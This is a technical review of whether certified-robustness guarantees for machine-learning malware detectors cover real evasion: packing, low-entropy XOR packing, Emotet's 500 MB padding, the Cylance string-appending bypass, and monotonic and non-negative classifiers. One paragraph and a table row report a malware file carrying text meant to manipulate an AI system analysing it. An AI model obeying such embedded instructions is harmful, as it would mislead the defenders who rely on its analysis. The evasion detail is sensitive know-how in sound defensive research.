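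The five properties can cover some of these mismatches because the proof depends only on how the tree changes, not on the cause. If a malformed file hides one branch from the parser, the effect on the features is the same as deleting that branch, so property A applies. Extra content that only the parser reads has the same effect as an insertion. But none of the five properties covers a trick that hides most of the tree, or one that hides one branch and adds another.

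### From old exploits to current PDF attacks

The malware in these tests is old and narrowly selected. Of the 500 PDFs that Xu and colleagues used, 333 exploit a set of Adobe Reader flaws catalogued in 2007 and the other 167 exploit a flaw catalogued in 2009. The researchers started from 10,980 malicious PDFs but observed network activity in the sandbox for only 1,414 of those they tested. Chen and colleagues reused these files for most of their attacks on working PDFs, with the same version of Adobe Reader on Windows XP.

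A detector's accuracy can change sharply between collections even without an attack. Hidost's developers reported that it missed 28 of 5,000 malicious PDFs. Xu and colleagues rebuilt files from the Contagio collection with their parser, and Hidost detected only 502 of the 1,384 that remained, or 36%. The cause could be the different malware or the rebuilding, which corrects malformed parts of a file. In either case, the verified accuracies of Chen and colleagues might also fall on another collection, since a malicious file that the detector misclassifies cannot count as verified.

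PDFs used for phishing are a harder case because they may contain no exploit. They show a link, a QR code or a false invoice, and the attack works only if the reader acts on it. Nothing happens when a sandbox only opens such a file, so Xu and colleagues' selection procedure would have excluded it.

Hidost's features also capture little of this kind of attack. They record which paths exist in the tree, but not the address behind a link or the picture in an image. A fraudulent invoice and a genuine one made with the same software can therefore have identical features. A detector that uses only those features must classify both files the same way, even after certified training, so it either misses the fraud or flags the genuine invoice.

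Replacing one link address or QR code with another may not change these features at all. A certificate would then cover the edit trivially, but only if the detector had already classified the original as malicious. Chen and colleagues argue that their properties could extend to other features and datasets because the properties follow PDF syntax. To be useful against phishing, the features would have to include where a link leads and what the page shows the reader, and the verification would have to cover every address and image an attacker might substitute.

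## What malware in use changes

In a laboratory attack, researchers have both the original program and the altered one, so they can count the edits. Malware collected from victims rarely comes with an earlier version, so studies of it report which techniques occur and how often, but only sometimes how many bytes they change. The best-documented technique is packing, which replaces almost everything in the stored program. The other techniques range from changing a single byte to adding more than 500 megabytes of padding.

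These studies also miss the most successful attacks. A file usually enters a malware collection because some antivirus product flagged it, so malware that no product ever detects is either missing from the data or labelled benign.

### Why packing changes nearly every byte

A packed file holds the compressed or encrypted program and a short unpacking routine that restores it in memory. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) describes six levels of packer complexity, from the simplest, which restore the whole program at once, to the most complex, which restore one fragment at a time, sometimes a single instruction.

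Well-encrypted data looks random, so an encrypted byte matches the original byte in the same position only once in 256 times. About 99.6% of positions differ, or roughly 249,000 in a program of 250,000 bytes. Edit distance is somewhat smaller because insertions and deletions can line up more matching bytes, but it still amounts to most of the file. That is far more than deletion smoothing can certify, and more than chunk voting's limit of about half the file.

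The attacker can also repack the same program with a new key. The unpacking routine may stay the same, but almost every byte of the encrypted part will change. Each victim can receive a file that is far from every other copy in edit distance, though all the copies do the same thing.

### How common packing is

Aghakhani and colleagues obtained data from a security vendor that had analysed files from customers around the world between 2015 and 2018. About 75% of the malicious files were packed, and so were up to 50% of the benign ones, depending on the quarter. They describe these figures as lower bounds.

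A closer check suggests that the true share of packed malware was higher. The researchers examined programs from 2017 with two systems that run a file to detect unpacking, and with several tools that recognise known packers. These found no packing in about 14% of the malware. But when the researchers inspected 20 of those files by hand, 18 contained unpacking routines that every tool had missed. If this small sample is representative, nearly all the malware in that collection was packed.

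Other counts are much lower, largely because of how they detect packing. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) used Detect It Easy, a tool that recognises common packers by their signatures. Joyce and colleagues took packer names from antivirus labels when they built EMBER2024. *MALET & Katalina* (2026) covers macOS malware, where packing appears to be rare.

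| Source | Files | How packing was detected | Share packed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghakhani and colleagues | Malware from a vendor's customers, 2015–2018 | Vendor's own analysis | About 75% |
| Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, in *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem* (2020) | 46,295 malicious Windows programs that look unpacked, 2013–2019 | Running each file | 31.5% |
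| *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* | Seven groups of Windows programs | Signatures of common packers | 3.1% to 8.9% in six groups, 24.5% in the other |
| Joyce and colleagues | 1.6 million malicious files in six formats, 2023–2024 | Names in antivirus labels | About 6% |
| *MALET & Katalina* | macOS malware | Static analysis | 1.36% (610 files) |

The low figures for Windows do not show that packing has declined. Signatures miss packers that malware authors write for themselves, and antivirus labels often leave out the packer's name. None of the table's counts of newer Windows files are based on checking for unpacking while the program ran, so they can't be compared with the 75% from 2015 to 2018.

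### Packed files that look unpacked

Many tools identify packing by entropy, which measures how evenly byte values occur on a scale from 0 to 8 bits per byte. Ordinary machine code averages about 6.2, while compressed and encrypted data come close to 8, so a common rule treats anything above 7 as packed.

Mantovani and colleagues tested how much packed malware this rule misses. They downloaded 50,000 Windows programs that more than 20 antivirus engines had flagged. In each program, the whole file, every section and any appended data had an entropy below 7. They ran each one in a virtual machine for up to 40 minutes and recorded whether it executed at least 800 bytes of code that it had first written to memory. They discarded 3,705 files that did too little to judge and found that 14,583 of the remaining 46,295 were packed.

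The 31.5% is the share of packed files among malware that passes an entropy test, not among all malware. It may be too low, because malware that recognises a virtual machine can stay inactive, and the researchers excluded packers that translate a program into a new instruction set and never restore the original code.

Most of the hidden packing was simple. In 76.7% of the packed files, the malware author had combined the code with a short key using XOR, an operation that flips selected bits. Even a one-byte key changes every byte of the code, but it leaves the entropy unchanged because each byte value is always replaced by the same other value.

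A rarer method, found in 0.3% of the packed files, only rearranges the bytes. Each byte value still occurs the same number of times, so the features that count byte values do not change, although the edit distance can be large. Appending a single byte, by contrast, shifts many features. A small budget in bytes can therefore cover very different edits from a small budget in features.

The study also gives reason to doubt counts of packed files that rely on signatures. Detect It Easy recognised no packer in any of the 46,295 files. The signatures in two other tools, PEiD and Manalyze, matched 1.7% to 2.6% of the packed files but 9.6% to 13.1% of the unpacked ones. Mantovani and colleagues inspected many of these matches and found almost no trace of the packers the tools had named.

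### A small block in a benign program

Another 5,386 files, or 11.6% of the sample, did contain high-entropy code, but in gaps that the entropy test had not covered. One family was a file infector, which spreads by inserting itself into existing programs. It placed its encrypted code between the headers and the first section, where the code took up about 2.6% of the file.

This is one of the few measurements of edit size in malware that attackers have used, and it falls well within the budgets of chunk voting. But the infector starts from a benign program, so the problem is the same as with benign PDFs. A certified "benign" verdict on the host program guarantees that the detector will accept the infected copy, provided that the infector's header changes also fit within the budget.

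Certified accuracy combines results for benign and malicious files, which obscures this problem. A larger certified radius for benign files makes the detector less safe against this kind of malware.

### Classifiers that learn the packer

Classifiers can still be useful when programs are packed. Aghakhani and colleagues collected 50,724 programs, repacked them with nine widely available packers and one of their own, and trained classifiers on up to 56,543 static features. They report results from random forests, which combine many decision trees, but neural networks, including MalConv, performed similarly.

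When the training data contained packed malware and only unpacked benign programs, the classifier wrongly flagged 23.4% of packed benign programs, compared with 2.6% of unpacked ones. In a second test, the benign training files used four packers and the malicious files used the other five. When the researchers swapped the packers in the test set, accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, far below chance, because the classifier had learned to recognise the packer and ignore the program inside.

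The classifier did better when it was trained on both benign and malicious files from the same packer. Its false-alarm rate was then between 3.5% and 9.9%, and it missed between 2.7% and 8.9% of the malware. Packers leave some of the original file readable, including parts of its resources, its list of imported functions and a header with compiler details. These remnants help separate benign from malicious files in a given collection, but they may be unrelated to what the program does.

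When researchers left one packer out of a classifier's training data, the classifier wrongly flagged up to 83% of the benign programs packed with it. A classifier trained on all nine packers still missed about 42% of packed malware from outside the laboratory, whose authors often use their own packers.

The researchers wrote the tenth packer themselves. It encrypts the whole program and appends it to a file that is otherwise the same for every program. A classifier trained on the packer's output was still 72.67% accurate, because the benign programs in the collection tended to be larger, and file size and entropy revealed this difference. Without those two features, and with the others chosen from a balanced sample, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

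Commercial products did no better. In February 2019, the researchers submitted 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious programs for each packer to VirusTotal and recorded the verdicts of six engines that use machine learning on static features. The engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the benign programs. For every engine and packer, the share of malicious programs flagged was within two percentage points of the share of benign ones, so the engines barely distinguished harmful programs from harmless ones.

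A certificate would not correct a detector's reliance on traces of the packer. It could prove that a packed file keeps its "malicious" verdict after a small edit, even if the verdict depends entirely on those traces. Switching to another packer removes them and changes far more bytes than the certificate covers.

Packing can also distort measured certified accuracy. Aghakhani and colleagues warn that datasets labelled by antivirus products may contain packed benign programs marked as malware. VTFeed avoids some of these errors by leaving out benign files that any product flagged, but this probably removes many packed benign programs, which a detector is most likely to misclassify.

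### Text appended to fool a commercial product

*Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), by the Australian company Skylight Cyber, showed that appended text could defeat a widely used antivirus product from Cylance. Skylight's researchers reverse-engineered the product and found that it computed 7,000 features from each file, many of them based on the text strings inside. The product also had a list of exceptions for certain benign programs, including an online game. The researchers guessed that strings from that game might make the main model more likely to classify a file as benign.

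The researchers tested the idea on a copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords, with one byte already changed. The product scored files from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most benign), and gave this copy −852. After they appended about 5 MB of strings from the game, the score rose to +999. They later cut the added text to 60 KB by keeping only the strings the model used, and report that the method still worked.

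Skylight Cyber says the method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported rate as about 85% and the rate in Cylance's own tests as 50%. Cylance responded by removing the features that were easiest to manipulate and adding checks for tampering. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings from working, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly still allow similar attacks.

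At 60 KB, the shorter text is still more than 400 times larger than the 138-byte limit of deletion smoothing. Chunk voting could certify a detector against an insertion of this size if the original program is large enough. For a 250,000-byte file, 60 KB is about 24% of the original size, and chunk voting certified most of its test files against insertions of that proportion. The original 5 MB text would be too large to certify against for any program smaller than 5 MB. But Cylance's product did not use chunk voting, so a defender would have to replace the detector to get this guarantee.

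The first edit to Mimikatz changed a single byte, which almost any byte certificate would cover. Cylance detected this copy, which Skylight Cyber says put it ahead of more than half of its competitors. If so, many products were missing malware after the smallest possible edit, probably because they relied on exact matches with known files. A certified detector would prevent that kind of evasion, but so would many ordinary classifiers, as Cylance's result shows.

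The Cylance case demonstrated the method on a real product, but it is not evidence that criminals used it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) makes the same distinction in its review of supposedly real-world attacks. Academics carried out some of these against production systems without malice, so it is unclear who would want to attempt them in practice.

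### Malware padded to 500 megabytes

Criminals have used padding on a much larger scale. Emotet is malware that spreads through email attachments. In March 2023, its operators sent Word documents containing a macro, a small program that downloads the main malware as a Windows library file (DLL). Trend Micro's *Emotet Returns Now Adopts Binary Padding for Evasion* reports that they padded both the document and the DLL to more than 500 MB. According to ZeroSecurity, a news site citing Trend Micro's figures, the DLL grew from 616 KB to 548.1 MB, about 890 times its original size.

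The padding was mostly zero bytes at the end of the file. Netskope's *Emotet Comeback* explains that it was meant to get past security products that do not scan large files. It did not need to make the file look benign, because a skipped file never reaches the classifier. A certificate does not help in that case, since it covers only the verdicts a detector gives.

Even if a detector scanned the whole file, the padding would exceed every published budget. With 512-byte chunks, chunk voting would count about 1,200 votes from the original DLL and more than a million from the zeros. The detector could still flag the file as malware if its base classifier did not treat chunks of zeros as benign.

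Emotet also shows how poorly edit distance can reflect an attacker's effort. Zeros compress extremely well, and Trend Micro's *EMOTET Returns With New Spam Campaign* (2023) notes that the 500 MB document arrived in a ZIP file of at most 700 KB. The operators inserted hundreds of millions of bytes with almost no effort. Edit distance may approximate effort when an attack consists of repeated local edits, but not when it relies on padding.

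The operators also made a much smaller addition to the same documents, inserting passages from *Moby Dick* in white text on a white page. ZeroSecurity reports that some products treat Office files containing only a macro and an image as suspicious, and that the hidden text was meant to avoid this. This is a rare documented case of criminals adding harmless content to influence a verdict, although in a document rather than an executable.

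Research datasets tend to leave out very large files. EMBER2024 excludes anything over 100 MB, and the chunk-voting experiments used programs of at most 1 MB. Results from either cannot show how a detector would handle Emotet's padding.

### Rebuilt and rewritten programs

Malware authors who have the source code can change a program before compiling it. Changing the compiler or its settings can alter instructions throughout the file, and translating the program into another language replaces nearly all of its code. Mantovani and colleagues note that popular compilers have add-ons that obfuscate code, rewriting it to make it harder to understand. Obfuscated code can run without being unpacked, so a test for unpacking doesn't detect it, and the packing counts leave it out.

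EMBER2024 indirectly shows how much malware varies. Twelve malware families account for 550,087 of its malicious files, an average of about 700 files per family per week. Those are the files left after Joyce and colleagues compared short fingerprints of the files' byte patterns within each week and kept only one of any pair that was too similar. The remaining files in a family must therefore differ substantially from one another.

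The dataset does not show why programs in the same family differ. Some variants may come from automatic polymorphism, which gives each copy a different form, and others from repacking, recompilation or new features. Family names also come from antivirus labels, which can group unrelated programs. Whatever the cause, a certificate for one member of a family would probably not cover the others.

An ordinary classifier with no robustness certificate can still recognise many new malware variants. A decision-tree model trained on the first 52 weeks of EMBER2024 detected 94.48% of malware from the following 12 weeks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It succeeded because new variants shared features with old ones, however many bytes had changed.

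A language model could let attackers rewrite malware with less work by producing many versions of the same source code. The resulting edits would resemble other rewrites and could be just as large. The packing surveys cover files from before such models were widely available, and EMBER2024 does not record whether a person or a model wrote the code, so neither can show how often this happens.

Check Point Research documents a file, uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal in June 2025, that contained text meant to manipulate an AI system analysing it. Whoever built the file added instructions for the AI system but did not rewrite the program to hide what it did. The upload does not show that anyone used the file against a victim. A byte certificate might cover a short text of this kind, but only for the classifier it was computed for, not for a language model that reads the file afterwards.

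### Malware that every antivirus product first missed

Joyce and colleagues also collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal initially detected. They rescanned files at least 30 days later and kept those that at least five unrelated products then detected. About three-quarters of the files they kept are Windows programs. The researchers call the collection a "challenge set" because it tests detectors on malware that evaded detection in practice.

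The files were also harder for a new classifier. On the ordinary test set of Windows programs, it scored a randomly chosen malicious file as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one 99.8% of the time. On the challenge set, it did so 96.6% of the time, which means it ranked pairs in the wrong order about 19 times as often.

The detector did better on new malware families than on the challenge set. Joyce and colleagues tested it on 2,709 files from 75 families absent from the training data. They used a score that summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the detector catches more malware, where 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.90 on the new families and 0.57 on the challenge set. Malware is rarer in the new-family test, which should make a high score harder to reach, so the challenge files were probably more difficult for reasons other than being new.

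The researchers do not identify those reasons. They tag malware by features such as behaviour and packer, but do not report which techniques the challenge files used or how far each file was from an earlier version. The set can show whether a certified detector catches more evasive malware, but not whether the evasions fell within its certified radius. It also contains only malware that was eventually detected, because files that still had no detections after the rescan counted as benign.

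### Attackers choose cheap methods

Much laboratory work assumes an attacker who uses a detector's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the score. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no real incident that involved this method. The database includes the Cylance report, but that attack was a demonstration and relied on strings from a game.

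Apruzzese and colleagues then examined data from a security company's detector for phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that had been known for decades. They argue that an attacker will choose the easiest method that works, and that studies should measure an attack's difficulty by the human effort it takes as well as the number of queries to the detector.

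A 2021 competition on evading phishing detectors supports the point about effort. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted a solution first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an optimisation algorithm.

This evidence is limited to web pages, which are easier to edit than executables. The company's data also included only pages the detector was uncertain about, so any it confidently labeled benign would be missing. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their finding for network intrusion and argues that simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical there.

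*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best. This is much the same strategy as a gradient attack, but it chooses candidate changes less efficiently. The lack of gradient attacks therefore does not rule out small, targeted edits.

For certificates, the size of the easiest edit matters much more than how the attacker searches for it. Packing and padding require little knowledge of the detector, and both make changes far larger than the certified budgets, so an attacker who can use them has no reason to search for a 100-byte change.

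### Observed techniques and certified budgets

The table separates techniques found in malware from those that have only been demonstrated. The published radius over EMBER features lacks a valid proof, so the last column shows what a feature certificate would have to cover.

| Technique | Share of the file changed | Evidence of use | Byte certificate | Chunk certificate | Feature certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
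| Packing with encryption or compression | Nearly all of the stored program | Common in malware, 2015–2018; no comparable recent count | No | No | Would have to cover the loss of most features of the original |
| Simple packing that keeps entropy low | Up to all of the code | 31.5% of malware that passed an entropy test, 2013–2019 | No | No, if most of the file is code | Some byte counts may stay the same, but other features change |
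| Encrypted code placed between the headers and first section | About 2.6% in one file infector | Found in malware, 2013–2019 | Only for very small blocks | Yes by size, but it would protect the benign verdict on the host program | Same problem with benign hosts |
| One changed byte | One byte | Demonstration, 2019 | Yes | Yes, with a sufficient margin of votes | Only with a proven limit on how far one byte moves the features |
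| Text appended from a benign program | 60 KB, or 24% of a 250,000-byte program | Demonstration on a commercial product, 2019 | No | Often, if the program is much larger than the text | Would have to cover all the added strings |
| Zeros appended to the file | About 890 times the original size | Emotet, March 2023 | No | No | Would have to cover large changes in file size and byte counts |
| Recompilation, translation or other rewriting | Unknown without the earlier version; potentially most of the code | Large variation within families, 2023–2024, but the cause is unknown | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible only if the chosen features survive the rewrite |
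| Text addressed to an AI analyst | Unknown | One file uploaded in June 2025 | Possibly by size, but not for the AI analyst | Possibly by size, but not for the AI analyst | Not for the AI analyst |

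## Guarantees that do not depend on the size of the edit

Some detectors are guaranteed to withstand certain kinds of edit of any size, whereas a certified radius covers every kind of edit up to a certain size. The main examples are monotonic classifiers, whose maliciousness score can never fall when their chosen features increase. An attacker can add 60 KB or 500 MB to a file without lowering the score, as long as the edit reduces none of those features. Packing usually reduces some of them because it hides the program's strings and imports.

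### Why adding content cannot lower the score

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, proposed this property as a defence against evasion. Write x ≤ x′ when no feature has a lower value in x′ than in x. A classifier f is monotonic if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

For example, a hypothetical detector has three yes-or-no features. It adds the weights of the features present in a file and labels the file malicious if the total is at least 4.

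| Feature | Weight in an ordinary detector | Weight in a monotonic detector |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to another program's memory | +3 | +3 |
| Sets itself to start with Windows | +2 | +2 |
| Contains text from a popular game | −4 | 0 |

A malicious file with the first two features scores 5 on both detectors. Adding the game text cuts the ordinary score to 1, so the file passes as benign, but the monotonic score stays at 5. The monotonic detector has no negative weights, so an extra feature can only raise its score or leave it unchanged. But if the attacker removes the first feature, the monotonic score drops to 2 and the file passes.

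The guarantee applies to the whole model, so there is no need to calculate a radius for each file. Every malicious file that the detector catches is certified against additions of any size, so certified accuracy on malware equals the ordinary detection rate.

The guarantee also protects only malicious verdicts, so additions can still turn a benign verdict into a malicious one. Unlike a certified radius, it therefore does not preserve a benign verdict when an attacker hides malware in the file, but the detector still has to recognise that malware.

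### Choosing the features and paying for them

Monotonicity is useful only if attackers cannot easily lower the feature values. Incer and colleagues examined 13 categories of features from an earlier detector and kept eight, which contained about 100,000 of the 200,000 features. They dropped header metadata and the network addresses a program contacts because an attacker can change both at will. They kept imported libraries and the file, registry and process operations that a sandbox records, because removing these could break the malware.

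Some features needed redesigning. An attacker can strip a trusted company's signature from a program but would struggle to obtain one, so the signature feature is 1 when the signature is absent. The earlier detector had a separate feature for each packer, so an attacker could have lowered one of them by switching packers. Incer and colleagues replaced these with a single feature that is 1 if their tools detect any packer.

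They tested the result on 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. The monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of malware on average, with 1.0% false alarms. An ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6%, with 0.9% false alarms. The gap in detection ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points across the five dates.

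The paper calls this gap of about 13 points the cost of security. It amounts to about 17% of the malware that the ordinary classifier caught. The monotonic classifier has fewer features as well as a constraint on how it uses them, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the constraint alone.

A defender can recover most of the loss by running both classifiers and flagging a file if either one flags it. In one such combination, detection rose to 73% with 1.1% false alarms. The guarantee covers the 56% of malware that the monotonic classifier caught by itself, but an attacker could still hide the other 17% by adding content.

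### Non-negative networks for raw bytes

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, applied the same idea to MalConv by resetting negative weights to zero after each training step. The resulting network can learn signs of malware but not signs of harmless software, and it classifies a file as benign unless it finds enough evidence of malware. They also built a non-negative version of a simpler detector that records which six-byte sequences occur in a file.

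The researchers tested MalConv by appending an unused section, designed using the model's weights, to each of 1,000 malicious files. The altered files evaded ordinary MalConv 95.4% of the time and the non-negative version 0.6% of the time. Adding the 41 sequences most typical of benign files always defeated the ordinary version of the simpler detector but never the non-negative version.

Both detectors became less accurate on unaltered files. MalConv's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 89.4%, and the share of malware it detected fell from 97.2% to 88.8%. The simpler detector's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.1%.

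In theory, none of the appended sections should have defeated non-negative MalConv. Fleshman and colleagues traced the 0.6% to the special value that fills the unused part of the network's input when a file is short. The network had learned to treat this padding as slightly malicious, probably because the malware in its training data was smaller on average than the benign software. Appended content, even random bytes, replaced some of the padding and so removed a malicious feature. The researchers suggest setting the padding's learned values to zero so that it cannot influence the verdict.

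The value of such a guarantee depends on how fragile the ordinary network is. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that appending bytes from benign files defeated ordinary MalConv on at most 1% of 1,000 malicious files. An attack that used the network's gradients to choose 10 KB of padding succeeded on 16.8%. The test files may have been unusually easy to classify, since the first 4 KB of each were enough for almost perfect results.

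### Whether the guarantee survives a softmax output

Fleshman and colleagues gave their malware network a single output, which a sigmoid function converts to a probability. Other networks have two outputs, m for malicious and b for benign, and combine them with a softmax function:

probability of malware = e^m / (e^m + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − m)).

Non-negative weights prevent added content from lowering the malicious output, m, but added content can still raise the benign output, b. If m is 5 and b is 3, the probability of malware is 88%. If appended text raises m to 5.5 and b to 7, the probability falls to 18%. The verdict depends on the difference between m and b, so a feature with a larger weight for "benign" than for "malicious" acts as if it had a negative weight. Fleshman and colleagues cite a proof that any non-negative softmax network has an equivalent network without the constraint,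 so the guarantee does not hold for networks with a softmax output.

This probably explains why later papers describe non-negative MalConv as vulnerable to appended content. A 2019 contest, announced in Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, challenged entrants to alter 50 malicious programs to evade three detectors while still working. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Security*, evaded all three detectors with every program. Appending 10,000 or more strings from benign software substantially weakened one of the detectors, a non-negative MalConv.

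Ceschin and colleagues describe ordinary MalConv as having a softmax output and say the non-negative version has the same structure. If so, the contest model never had the guarantee, and its failure is not evidence against a sigmoid version. The contest model also raised far too many false alarms to be useful, flagging 87.7% of the 448 programs in a clean Windows installation.

Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2021) offer another explanation in *Mal2GCN*, arguing that MalConv cannot be monotonic because its embedding layer replaces each byte with eight learned numbers. This objection is valid when an attacker overwrites bytes, since the new byte's numbers may be lower than the old one's, but appended bytes replace only padding. If the padding's values are zero and all the network's weights and intermediate values are non-negative, appending cannot lower the response of any window, so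 it cannot lower the score.

Their experiment tests a different kind of edit. They inserted harmless-looking code into the source of one malicious program and compiled 2,000 variants. Ordinary MalConv detected 7.15% of them and the non-negative version only 0.08%. Recompiling changed the program's existing bytes, and the researchers suggest this destroyed the sequences the network detects. The result shows that the guarantee is narrow, but does not disprove it for appended content.

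### The by-design theorem

Gimenez and colleagues write P ≤ P′ if the transformations available to an attacker can turn program P into program P′. A detector is robust if, whenever it classifies P as malicious, it also classifies every such P′ as malicious. If none of the transformations can lower any feature, then a monotonic classifier that uses those features is robust, however many bytes they change.

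Their main theorem states the converse, that every robust detector can be split into a preprocessing step, which converts the original features into new ones, and a monotonically increasing function of the new features. The proof ranks all feature lists by the score the detector gives them. Preprocessing replaces each list with its position in the ranking, and the second step converts that position back into a score. The second step is monotonic because a higher position never has a lower score.

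The theorem as stated is weaker than it looks, because the same construction works for a detector that is not robust. Security also requires that the attacker cannot lower the new features. The proof treats this as a consequence of robustness, but the definition of robustness protects only the verdict. If the threshold is 0.5, an edit could lower a file's score from 0.9 to 0.8, and with it the file's position in the ranking, without violating the definition.

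Using the detector's verdict as the new feature (1 for malicious, 0 for benign) repairs the argument. The repaired theorem shows that requiring a monotonic form excludes no robust detector in principle. However, it gives little help in finding one, because building the preprocessing step this way requires already having a robust detector.

### ERDALT and learning from examples of attacks

Gimenez and colleagues also developed ERDALT, which tries to learn a suitable preprocessing step from examples. Suppose an attacker can replace calls to one Windows function with calls to an equivalent function. Each replacement lowers the first function's count by one and raises the second's by one, so the first count is not safe to use. The sum of the two counts does not change, so a monotonic classifier can use it.

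ERDALT subtracts each original file's features from those of its altered version. Its first layer computes weighted sums of the features, and training penalises any sum that is negative for these differences. A monotonic network then classifies the file from the sums. If no single transformation lowers any of the sums, no sequence of transformations does either, because their effects add up. ERDALT is therefore provably robust if training covers every possible effect of the attacker's transformations and none of those effects lowers a sum.

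The researchers call ERDALT empirically robust because the 1,033 training examples may not include everything an attacker can do. The proof also assumes that the transformations have a fixed, finite set of effects on the features, whatever program the attacker starts from. This is doubtful for EMBER features, which include the proportions of different byte values, because appending the same text changes those proportions much more in a small file than in a large one. In addition, a training penalty discourages negative results but doesn't rule them out.

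The researchers ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had classified correctly, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The table gives the share of these files that the detector still classified as malicious after every attack. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random benign one.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Files that resisted every attack |
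|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT, also trained on altered malware | EMBER | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest | EMBER, without features that the example attacks lowered | 95.2% | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Monotonic network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |
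| Monotonic decision trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |

Making the network monotonic without changing the EMBER features reduced its resistance, because added content can lower many of those features. ERDALT did much better, but not as well as simply removing the features that the example attacks had lowered. Of the detectors in the table, only the two monotonic ones with hand-picked features have a proof, and they were the worst at separating malware from benign software.

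All the attacks came from one software package, so the tests say little about how ERDALT would handle a new kind of edit.

### Function graphs and sets of strings

Kargarnovin and colleagues designed Mal2GCN to use a map of which functions in a program call each other, with counts of selected library calls and text strings in each function, instead of raw bytes. With non-negative weights, it detected all 2,000 variants in their test, although these came from a single program. Its accuracy on unaltered files was 96.4%, compared with 97.4% without the constraint.

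The paper argues that added code can only raise Mal2GCN's score. That holds for extra calls and strings inside existing functions, but new functions can lower the score because the network averages its results over all functions. If two functions have values of 4 and 2, the average is 3. Adding four functions with a value of zero lowers it to 1.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) avoids this problem with MalSets, a detector for Android apps. MalSets treats an app as a set of text strings that describe its permissions, function calls and other features. A neural network converts each string into a list of numbers, and the detector keeps the highest value in each position across all the strings. Adding a string can raise these maximums but never lower them. The final layer has only non-negative weights, so adding strings cannot lower the score.

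The network that reads the strings needs no such constraint, which helps keep the detector accurate. It can also interpret strings that were absent from its training data, whereas earlier monotonic detectors ignored them. In the test period, 85% of the distinct strings had not appeared in the training year.

Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets on apps from 2021, updated it monthly and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Five attacks inserted up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps into each malicious app. None evaded MalSets, as expected from the proof. MalSets also performed as well as the leading detectors when there was no attack, so the large loss that Incer and colleagues measured is not inevitable.

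The result may not fully apply to Windows programs. Herzog and colleagues note that sets of strings describe only part of a Windows program, and that detectors also use header values and byte counts, which do not necessarily increase when an attacker adds content. They exclude removal and obfuscation from their threat model.

### Monotonic models in a commercial product

Microsoft added monotonic models to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus in late 2018, citing the work of Incer and colleagues. In a 2019 account, it reported using three. They detected less malware overall than its ordinary models, so Microsoft combined the results of both kinds. Each month, one monotonic model blocked files that no other model caught, on an average of 200,000 devices.

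That figure is evidence that the model was useful in practice, but it does not show how many of the blocked files contained content added to fool a classifier. Microsoft's main example is malware with a valid digital signature. Attackers had impersonated real businesses to obtain signing certificates, and the LockerGoga ransomware carried a trusted signature. The monotonic models did not use signatures as an input, so signing a file could not make them classify it as safer.

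Microsoft also expected these models to stop the attack on Cylance's product, in which researchers appended text from a game. The guarantee covers that edit if the model classified the original file as malicious.

### Which edits each guarantee covers

Appended content is the easiest edit to guarantee against, because it usually leaves the existing features in place. Adding a section is slightly harder for a detector that reads bytes, because the attacker must also change the headers. Inserting content near the front of a file can shift everything after it into different windows, which breaks the guarantee for non-negative MalConv.

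None of these guarantees covers removing content unless the detector treats the removal as suspicious, as Incer and colleagues' detector does with missing signatures. They cover moving content only if the features ignore position. The PDF features that Chen and colleagues chose record the path to each object, so moving an exploit to another branch can change a feature from 1 to 0 and lower a monotonic classifier's score.

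Packing defeats most of these guarantees by removing the strings, imports and byte patterns that the detector relies on. Gimenez and colleagues include the number of imported functions among their 40 hand-picked features because they consider it hard to reduce automatically. But a packer can hide most imports automatically without the source code, so their guarantee holds only if the threat model excludes packing.

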